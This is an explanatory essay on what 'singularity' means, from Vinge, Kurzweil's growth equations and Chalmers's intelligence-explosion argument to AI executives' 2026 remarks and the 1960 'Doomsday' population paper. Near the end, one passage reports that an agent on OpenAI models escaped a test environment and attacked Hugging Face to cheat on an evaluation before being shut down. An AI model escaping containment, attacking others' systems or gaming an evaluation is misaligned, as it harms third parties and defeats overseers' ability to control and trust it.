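Bostrom also called it a mental block. He pointed out that Unpredictability is the very strong claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, and that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that it would keep the values its makers gave it if they avoided serious mistakes. He thought one could therefore learn a good deal about the future by asking what those people valued.

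Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what "unknowable" could mean. If it meant unpredictable, he thought the claim was ridiculous, because prediction doesn't require certainty. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but people could reasonably think it very likely. We can also learn what future technology won't do without knowing what it will look like. Relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that no machine, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states.

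None of these arguments involves a growth curve. Nielsen's limits would constrain a superintelligence equally whether it took an afternoon or a thousand years to arrive, and Hanson's point about abstract thought concerns the kind of mind we have, regardless of how fast the superintelligence is. Even if Vinge had claimed a literal infinity and the critics had refuted it, they would still have had to answer the goldfish comparison.

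Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only intuitions. These still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the processes beneath it. He also admitted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach. He liked to speculate about superhumans, and said that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" that people did so. His weaker claim was that superhumans would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still thought this very credible, and Hanson found it hard to object to.

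Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" in the same thread and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seems to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. The complaint is a little unfair, since Vinge had offered the analogy with evolution, but he never turned it into an estimate that anyone could check.

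A few days later, Vinge also conceded on the list that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. He kept the word "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human, and because "horizon" suggested that the same person would still be there at the end to look back.

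He had first heard this objection in 1982. In a 2008 interview included in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalls introducing the term at a conference, where the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything he said except the term itself. Moravec intended to "ride that curve", and expected it to look smooth to anyone riding it. On this view the singularity resembles an event horizon, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing anything unusual. Vinge still favoured the goldfish analogy, and could still imagine a takeoff of about a hundred hours, though most of his friends could not. But he conceded that his claim about unintelligibility might be "a moot point if, as we go there, we become smarter ourselves".

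## Does Kurzweil's growth curve ever reach infinity?

The curve that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses for his forecasts never reaches infinity. Vinge had not specified a curve, but Kurzweil wrote down several growth equations, and some of the ones he rejected do blow up. Those differ from the one he kept in a small assumption about how spending on computers responds to progress.

### What Kurzweil says the word means

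In the part of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* headed "The Singularity Is Near", Kurzweil (2001) explains both technical senses of "singularity". In mathematics it "implies infinity", and in physics it means a place of infinite power, such as the center of a black hole. He himself uses the word for the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology appears to be growing at infinite speed. Mathematically, he adds, "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

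Kurzweil repeats this almost word for word on page 24 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). On page 7 he defines the Singularity as "a future period" of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. On page 9 he writes that growth will be finite but will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who have not enhanced their brains. He also prints a graph of 1/x on page 23 and comments that such a function "never actually achieves an infinite value".

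Kurzweil is more direct in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He writes on page 1, "I use the term as a metaphor", and says he is not predicting infinite rates of change, since exponential growth does not imply infinity. On page 2 he explains that the metaphor captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current intelligence, though he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

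Kurzweil has therefore denied the literal blow-up in all three works and claims only a weak limit to prediction. On page 29 of the 2005 book, he says that looking past the "event horizon" is difficult but not impossible. He has been less consistent about which part of a black hole he means. The 2001 and 2024 passages describe the center, but in 2006 he wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity.

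### From exponential to double exponential

Kurzweil's model has three variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is "world knowledge" about how to build computers, and t is time. He presents it in the 2001 essay and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book.

He starts with two assumptions: computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c1W), and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c2V). Substituting the first into the second gives

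dW/dt = c1c2W

This is the r = 1 equation, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

Kurzweil thought this was too slow. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He therefore added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too (N = c3e^(c4t)). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

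dW/dt = c1c2c3e^(c4t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is everything in front of the W, and it rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. (The 2001 essay contains a slip here. Its formula multiplies t by t in the exponent, which makes it a curve of the type e^(kt²), a slower kind of super-exponential growth. The 2005 appendix has the right form.)

For his forecasts, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to a list of twentieth-century machines. In his formula, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^x - 11) calculations per second, where x is the number of centuries since 1900. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled every 4.1 years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000. In 2045 it doubles about every eight months, growing by a factor of 2.7 in a year. That is very fast, but "nearly vertical" overstates it. The doubling time does not fall to an hour until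 about 2757.

### The equations that blow up

In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers whether new knowledge multiplies the speed of progress instead of adding to it. He writes this as dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, and shows that W becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. The roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed something similar, which he explains in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Kurzweil then notes that even "the modest dW/dt = W²" leads to a singularity, as does any power of W above 1.

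The table compares these cases. In each one, W starts at 1 and the constant in front is 0.1 a year. In the second row, spending grows at 10% a year, and in the last row, C is e.

| Assumption | Growth law | W at year 3 | W at year 9 | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is constant | 0.1W | 1.35 | 2.46 | never |
| Spending grows exponentially with time | 0.1e^(0.1t)W | 1.42 | 4.30 | never |
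| Spending is proportional to knowledge | 0.1W² | 1.43 | 10 | year 10 |
| Knowledge multiplies the speed of progress | 0.1e^W | 2.69 | already infinite | year 3.7 |

The second and third rows are less than 1% apart at year 3, and they differ only in what makes spending grow. In the second row, which is Kurzweil's model, spending depends only on the date, so it would keep growing at the same rate even if computers stopped improving. But he explains the growth differently on page 25 of the book, where he says that people put more resources into advancing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. If so, spending should depend on W. When it is proportional to W, the result is the W² equation, which blows up. W still blows up if spending responds to it much more weakly. If spending doubles only when W has grown 1,024-fold, the growth law is W^1.1, and with the same constants the blow-up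 comes at year 100.

Kurzweil had noticed this three years before the book came out. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written dialogue with More, the philosopher who had told Vinge to expect a surge, he assumed that resources grow with knowledge just as computing power does. His growth law was dW/dt = W² + 1, where the 1 presumably stands for the steady work of human researchers. The solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2. Kurzweil remarked on "how easily the formulas can produce a mathematical singularity" and concluded that only a "rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates a surge from a wall of infinite change. He found the infinite version hard to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas "stop just short" of infinity.

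Stopping just short of infinity is an exception to a growth law and needs a cause. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil gives two reasons for rejecting the infinity. The first is that "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy seem to be finite. This is a good argument against a literal blow-up, but it does not favor his own curve, because a double exponential also eventually passes every finite limit. He partly accepts this, since he wrote in 2001 that physical limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries. His second reason is that the trends so far match a double exponential. The match would have to be very close to support his curve over a blow-up, because the second and third rows of the table are close at first.

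Kurzweil also suggests a mechanism that would keep growth finite. He adds a network effect to the simple model, so that growth is proportional to W + W log W. He argues that doubling the size of the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that its value to each user rises as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the whole network is worth n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil thinks is an overstatement. With Metcalfe's formula, the growth law would have contained a W² term, and W would have reached infinity in a finite time.

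The solution to Kurzweil's version is again a double exponential, and with the constants in the table it is exactly the curve in the second row. (The solution he prints is too large by a constant factor, which does not affect the conclusion.) So spending can respond to knowledge without producing an infinity, but only if the response is roughly logarithmic. Ord's example from the Forethought paper, A log A, stays finite for the same reason.

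Kurzweil's verbal story is closer to a blow-up than his equations are. On pages 24 and 25 of the book, he imagines a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than people do today, and so do a millennium of work in a year. They use the time to make themselves faster still, and once they think a million times faster, they make a century of progress in an hour. If each thousandfold increase in speed took a thousand years of work, the first would take these scientists a year, the next less than nine hours, and the one after that about half a minute. An infinite number of increases would then be complete about nine hours after the end of the first year. But Kurzweil doesn't say how much work each increase takes, and if the work gets harder quickly enough, the scientists' speed is finite at every date.

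A similar ambiguity has misled at least one critic. On page 11, Kurzweil says that people will make twenty years of progress, at the 2000 rate, in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty years' worth in the next seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes this literally, adds "and so on", and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit into the 28 years to 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These intervals shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

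### A bend that moves with the chart

If the curve never becomes infinite, it is unclear why any particular date on it should be called a singularity. Kevin Kelly made this objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published online in The Technium. He argued that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart looks almost vertical at its right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends, so the singularity is always near.

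You can check this with a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. Suppose one chart ends in year 10, another in year 20 and a third in year 30, each just tall enough to fit the curve. The table gives the curve's height as a share of the chart's height.

| | Chart ends in year 10 | Chart ends in year 20 | Chart ends in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 12.5% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Year 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
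| Year 17 | off the chart | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| Year 20 | off the chart | 100% | 0.1% |
| Year 27 | off the chart | off the chart | 12.5% |

The curve seems to bend upwards around year 7 on the first chart, year 17 on the second and year 27 on the third. On the second chart, year 7 is part of a flat line along the bottom. Any ten years of growth multiply the quantity by 1,024, so moving ten years along the curve has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. If that axis is logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

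This is a problem for one of Kurzweil's favorite phrases, the "knee of the curve". He says on page 9 of the book that technology is beginning to reach the knee, and marks it with an arrow on a graph on page 10. The arrow's position depends on where he chose to end the axes.

Kelly's other example is weaker because it involves a power law, not an exponential. Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones such as the first cells, writing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, the vertical axis shows how long the next took to arrive, and both are logarithmic. The points lie near a straight line, which on these axes represents a power law. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which would mean the singularity was already happening, and Kelly took this as more evidence that exponentials always seem to be exploding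 now. If milestones come 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before some date, and the pattern continues, infinitely many happen before that date. This is a true blow-up, but its date is the one the chart's maker chose to count back from.

The physicist Richard Jones is more careful about the mathematics in Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*. He points out that an exponential has no singularity, and that the percentage growth rate would have to keep rising to produce one. Jones doesn't think this is completely implausible, because faster computers help people design better chips. But he notes, as Hanson had, that the chips also get harder to design, and says it isn't clear which effect is stronger. He also doubts that any single number can measure technological progress.

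Both critics discuss exponential growth, but Kurzweil's forecasts use a double exponential, as one of Jones's readers mentioned in a comment. A double exponential does not look the same everywhere, because its doubling time keeps getting shorter. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2015, when the doubling time on Kurzweil's formula falls below one year. That date stands out only because people measure time in years. Kelly's conclusion therefore holds for Kurzweil's actual curve, although his argument needs some revision.

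### What is supposed to happen in 2045

Kurzweil answered Kelly within months in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He agrees that growth is smooth and that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He also rejects Drum's extended line, because one cannot extrapolate a chart whose time axis is logarithmic. He is concerned with the level the curve has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, the internet changed the world as it grew from 10 million to 20 million and then to 40 million, though the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot.

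Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads, on page 8 of the book, illustrates the point better. The pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of it, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. The day the pads cover the lake matters greatly to the fish, but it depends on the lake's size and is not a special point on the growth curve.

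For the Singularity, the combined intelligence of humanity corresponds to the lake. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He dates this event to 2045. In the dialogue with More, he explicitly distinguishes the Singularity from the arrival of human-level AI, which he expected in 2029, because human-level AI would not immediately change human identity so profoundly.

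A smooth curve can still cross an important threshold, so Kelly's objection does not refute a claim of this kind. It shows that 2045 cannot be a mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil had never said it was, and that nobody can find the date by looking for a bend in a graph. Kelly now seems to accept this. When he reposted the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that the real question was whether society would reorganize itself abruptly, as water freezes at a particular temperature, even if technology improved smoothly. In what appears to be his reply, Kelly agrees, admits that he conflated the two ideas, and says that such a transition could come "any day now".

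Kurzweil still needs to show that a billion is the right factor, but he barely justifies it. He says that a year's production of computers will first match all human brains in the early 2030s, but that this will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why that would not be disruptive enough, and suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened.

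Large changes in the factor move the date by relatively few years. With Kurzweil's fitted formula and a trillion dollars of spending a year, a factor of a million comes in about 2042, a billion in about 2049 and a trillion in about 2055. He can therefore be fairly definite about the decade without fixing an exact threshold, as long as the growth continues. But the same formula gives a factor of one around 2026, so the date still depends on whether the transformation needs a billion times human capacity or only as much as humans already have.

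Kurzweil has also changed his description of the threshold but not its date. In a statement reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he says that in 2045 humans will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, he says the merger will give people "millions of times" the computing power of their own biology. The 2005 figure compares a year's output of machines with the whole of humanity, while the later ones compare enhanced people with what they were before, so it would be a coincidence if all three gave the same year.

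These figures also measure capacity, and Kurzweil agrees that capacity is not enough without the right software. His case for the software depends on a separate forecast that scientists will soon understand the brain well enough to copy how it works. According to AI Impacts, he argues that this understanding is growing exponentially but never compares its pace with the hardware's, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time.

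## What do Chalmers and later writers mean by the word?

The philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" for a process in which machines design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He started from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that, unlike Kurzweil's forecast, does not rely on extending a curve.

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

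He doesn't say how much better each machine would be than its maker, or how long each would take to build. The word "explosion" doesn't imply a particular growth law either. Ordinary explosions are self-reinforcing and very fast, but they stop when the fuel runs out.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a chain of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

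1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or machines that do not want successors. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

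For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second depends on extendible methods, his term for methods that are easy to improve. Human reproduction isn't extendible, since having better sex does not make the resulting children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if AI comes from one of those, AI+ should follow.

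The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some amount, δ. That machine builds another, which exceeds it by at least δ, and so on. If the sequence continues long enough, it passes any given level of intelligence, including AI++.

To keep the sequence going, Chalmers needs to assume what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine that people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. Under this thesis, the best machine it can build is 10% more intelligent than the best that people can build, which is the first machine itself.

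### Ten percent per generation

If human intelligence is 1 and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the nth machine has an intelligence of 1.1^n. That is about 2.6 at generation 10, and it passes 100 at generation 49, a million at generation 145 and a billion at generation 218. The sequence passes every finite level after finitely many generations, but no machine in it is infinitely intelligent.

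Chalmers suggests, as an example, that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. Reaching that level takes 49 generations, so the argument would still hold if the proportionality thesis failed at the fiftieth. He accepts that one might reasonably doubt whether the thesis holds "all the way to infinity", and says it need only hold for the first hundred steps or so. The growth doesn't have to be exponential either. If humans score 100 and every generation adds ten points, a machine reaches 10,000 after 990 generations.

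The argument fails if the gains shrink too fast. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement then stays below about 21%, however many generations there are. If the nth gain is instead 10% divided by n, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement has no ceiling. But a hundredfold improvement would take about 60 billion billion generations, which is too slow to be a real explosion.

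The result also depends on the scale. A rise from 100 to 10,000 becomes a rise from 2 to 4 on a scale that counts powers of ten. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence. He also offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence, in which one ability, such as programming, improves itself and raises other abilities that depend on it.

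None of this specifies the timing. As with Vinge's machines, intelligence can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations occur before then. That depends on the generation time, the time between one AI system and its successor. In the table, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the first takes two years.

| Generation times | Hundredfold gain | Blow-up |
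|---|---|---|
| 2 years every time | year 98 | never |
| 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months, ... (2 years divided by n) | year 9 | never |
| 2 years, then shorter by a factor of 1.1 each time | year 21.8 | year 22 |
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, ... | just before year 4 | year 4 |

The machines in the second row reach the hundredfold mark almost thirteen years before those in the third, but only the third row ends in infinity.

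### Infinity in four years

The last row is Chalmers's own example. It combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers run on those computers, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before. Chalmers supposes that each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last. Within four years, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. He writes that this "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'".

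Chalmers doesn't expect a literal blow-up. If current physics is right, or if energy is merely finite, the doublings cannot go on forever. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. He grants that this might not be a singularity in the strict sense of mathematics and physics, but finds it "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate".

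We can check how similar it is by limiting speed. With no limit, the machines reach the hundredfold gain about a fifth of a microsecond before the end of year 4, when they are running 560 trillion times faster than the first one. Suppose instead that speed stops rising after 20 doublings, at about a million times the original. The machines reach that speed two minutes before the end of year 4, when they are only 6.7 times as intelligent as people. Each further generation takes one minute, so they reach the hundredfold gain 27 minutes into year 5. If speed stops rising at about a thousand times the original, they reach it 26 days into year 5.

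So Chalmers loses very little by giving up the infinity, provided that his other assumptions hold. One is that faster thinking shortens every part of the work. Max More had denied this in his 1998 reply to Vinge, because experiments and other organizations do not speed up when the designer does.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the "very strict" sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses a moderate "core sense", which is Good's intelligence explosion through machines that design machines. This sense applies "whether or not" there is also a speed explosion or "divergence to infinity", though his remarks on physics all but rule out the divergence.

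### "Rapid" enters the definition

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier article. He now defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

The word "rapid" matters to Chalmers's answer to Robin Hanson, who had called the conclusion too weak to be significant. Hanson pointed out that IQ scores were already rising and culture was developing, so superintelligence would arrive eventually. Chalmers replied that Hanson had left out the time limit. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would bring people to the level of AI+ at best. A singularity in Chalmers's sense therefore needs a minimum speed, but a rise in intelligence that takes decades could still qualify.

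The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates steps of at least δ, so the steps cannot shrink in this way. That answer is logically correct, but McDermott can still deny that such steps will keep coming. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue. He thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

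His own evidence for the thesis is thin. In 2010 he observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". This compares two people at the same stage of technology, so it doesn't address Hanson's objection to Vinge that improvements get harder to find as machines use up the easy ones.

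Chalmers also reports a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit what teaching can do. The form of the argument is therefore not enough to establish an explosion, and defenders of Good need separate evidence that AI design differs from teaching.

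Chalmers's definition doesn't require an infinity, but the idea seems to appeal to him. When he first came across the word in 1997, he was fascinated that "all of human history might converge to a single point", and he took this to be crucial to the singularity. He says he is a little disappointed that later discussions have moved away from it.

Others have moved further from the mathematical meaning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad assumes that a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that this will cause a discontinuity in human history.

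### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) was annoyed that people kept mashing different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, "typically exponential", which allow fairly precise forecasts. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

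The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky compares this to chess, where you would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The comparison involves a difference in ability but no growth curve.

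Yudkowsky places himself with Good in the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core claim is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, like a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to only nine more before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains about 13,800 improvements. The threshold for explosive growth is exactly 1, but even above it, the number of improvements in every round is finite.

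This school comes closest to a blow-up, because the rounds might also get shorter. But Yudkowsky expects progress to drop to the timescale of transistors, which sets a minimum time for each round, as human reaction times did for von Neumann. He also expects physical limits to apply, since he writes that the ascent would create superintelligence "before it hits physical limits".

None of the schools depends on anything becoming infinite, and their strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099 has to assume that smarter minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up progress.

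### Giving up the word

Nick Bostrom, who had separated three meanings of "singularity" in 1998, avoids the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He explains that people have used it confusedly in many senses and that it has picked up utopian, almost religious associations. Most of these senses and associations are irrelevant to his argument, so he prefers more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion". He isn't worried there that readers will expect a literal infinity. The confusion has lasted, and the entry on the word at LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, gives meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

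The Singularity Institute, the research organization that Yudkowsky had helped to found, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The institute said that it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil co-founded, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. It kept the underlying idea, and its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine.

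### How company leaders use it

The word became popular again in 2025 and 2026, when the heads of AI companies began to use it about the present. *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But it goes on to describe a gradual process that "happens bit by bit", in which people get used to one wonder after another. Altman writes that progress is exponential and "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve".

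Kevin Kelly had used the same property of exponentials to argue that there is no special moment to call a singularity. Altman accepts that the curve is smooth, but he uses the word to mean a period of fast change as the curve climbs.

Altman's essay describes feedback loops in which AI helps with AI research and robots may one day build robots. Some of these loops could in principle produce faster than exponential growth. But if a million robots double their number every year, there are about a billion after ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. When Altman imagines a decade of research done in a year, or in a month, he is describing progress 10 or 120 times as fast as before. He doesn't suggest that these multiples would rise without limit before some date.

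He has since been less consistent about whether we have reached the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him as saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In December, Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, insanlığın teknolojik tekillik döneminin eşiğinde olduğunu söyledi* reported that he had placed humanity on the threshold of it. The agency was paraphrasing him in Turkish, so the difference may come from its wording. In the same interview he made a modest point about prediction, that fast progress makes assets hard to value. For example, a superintelligence that designed better computing infrastructure might make today's chips worth less, but in other scenarios they could be worth more.

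Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, treats the singularity as a threshold. According to Electrek (2026), he declared early in the year that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. In a January podcast reported by LaPresse (2026), he compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and described AI's growth as exponential. The comparison makes his claim hard to check, because crossing an event horizon only limits what will be possible later. Electrek is sceptical because Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

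Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended a presentation in May 2026 by saying that we were at "the foothills of the singularity". He explained afterwards, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026), that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". The first remark suggests that the singularity is still ahead and the second that it has begun, but both describe a period. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might arrive in four years or sooner. At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted a century, that means ten centuries' worth of change in a decade, which is a hundred times the rate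 but still finite.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This is close to Good's idea, but it requires only that the process start, whereas Chalmers's definition requires it to reach superintelligence. Axios reported that, as of August 2026, AI was already automating parts of AI research, but people still chose the goals and checked the results.

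In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of these executives has defined the term. This is a little unfair to Hassabis, who had defined it, though vaguely. Marcus tries several other definitions: technology that grows beyond human control, people merging with AI, a future that nobody can forecast, and Good's machine that far surpasses everyone. He argues that the world of 2026 meets none of them, since people can still switch the systems off, for example.

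Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, accepts that escaping human control is part of a singularity, but says the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. But the agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

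## Who has predicted infinity at a date?

Several authors have published equations in which some quantity becomes infinite on a date they calculated, but almost none of them expected it to happen. The most famous of these dates is Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population would become infinite according to one of the equations. Yudkowsky came closest to a sincere forecast in 1996, when he was 17, and he qualified it heavily within two years.

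### Doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published that date in *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in the journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. This is true of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought humans were different because they can communicate. They borrowed an idea from game theory, the mathematics of strategy. Creatures that can't communicate play against one another, but people form coalitions, and eventually the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. Each additional person can then strengthen the coalition, so the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the population.

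To test this, they assumed that the growth rate was proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people, and left the data to determine k. They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had k = 0.990, which is so close to 1 that the growth rate is in effect proportional to the population. This is the r = 2 equation again, and the fitted curve is

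N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population doubles each time the number of years left falls by half. The curve misses the estimates by about 7% on average, and the date of the blow-up is uncertain by 5.5 years either way.

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls on about 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. It was perhaps only partly a joke, since the fit does give that date, but the uncertainty of 5.5 years makes the exact day meaningless.

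The article has many other jokes. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They ran the curve backwards to date "Adam", when N was 1, and got 200 billion years ago, far more than any astronomer's estimate of the age of the universe. They also mentioned a proposal to send the surplus population into space, and regretted that the travellers could not have a permit to come back.

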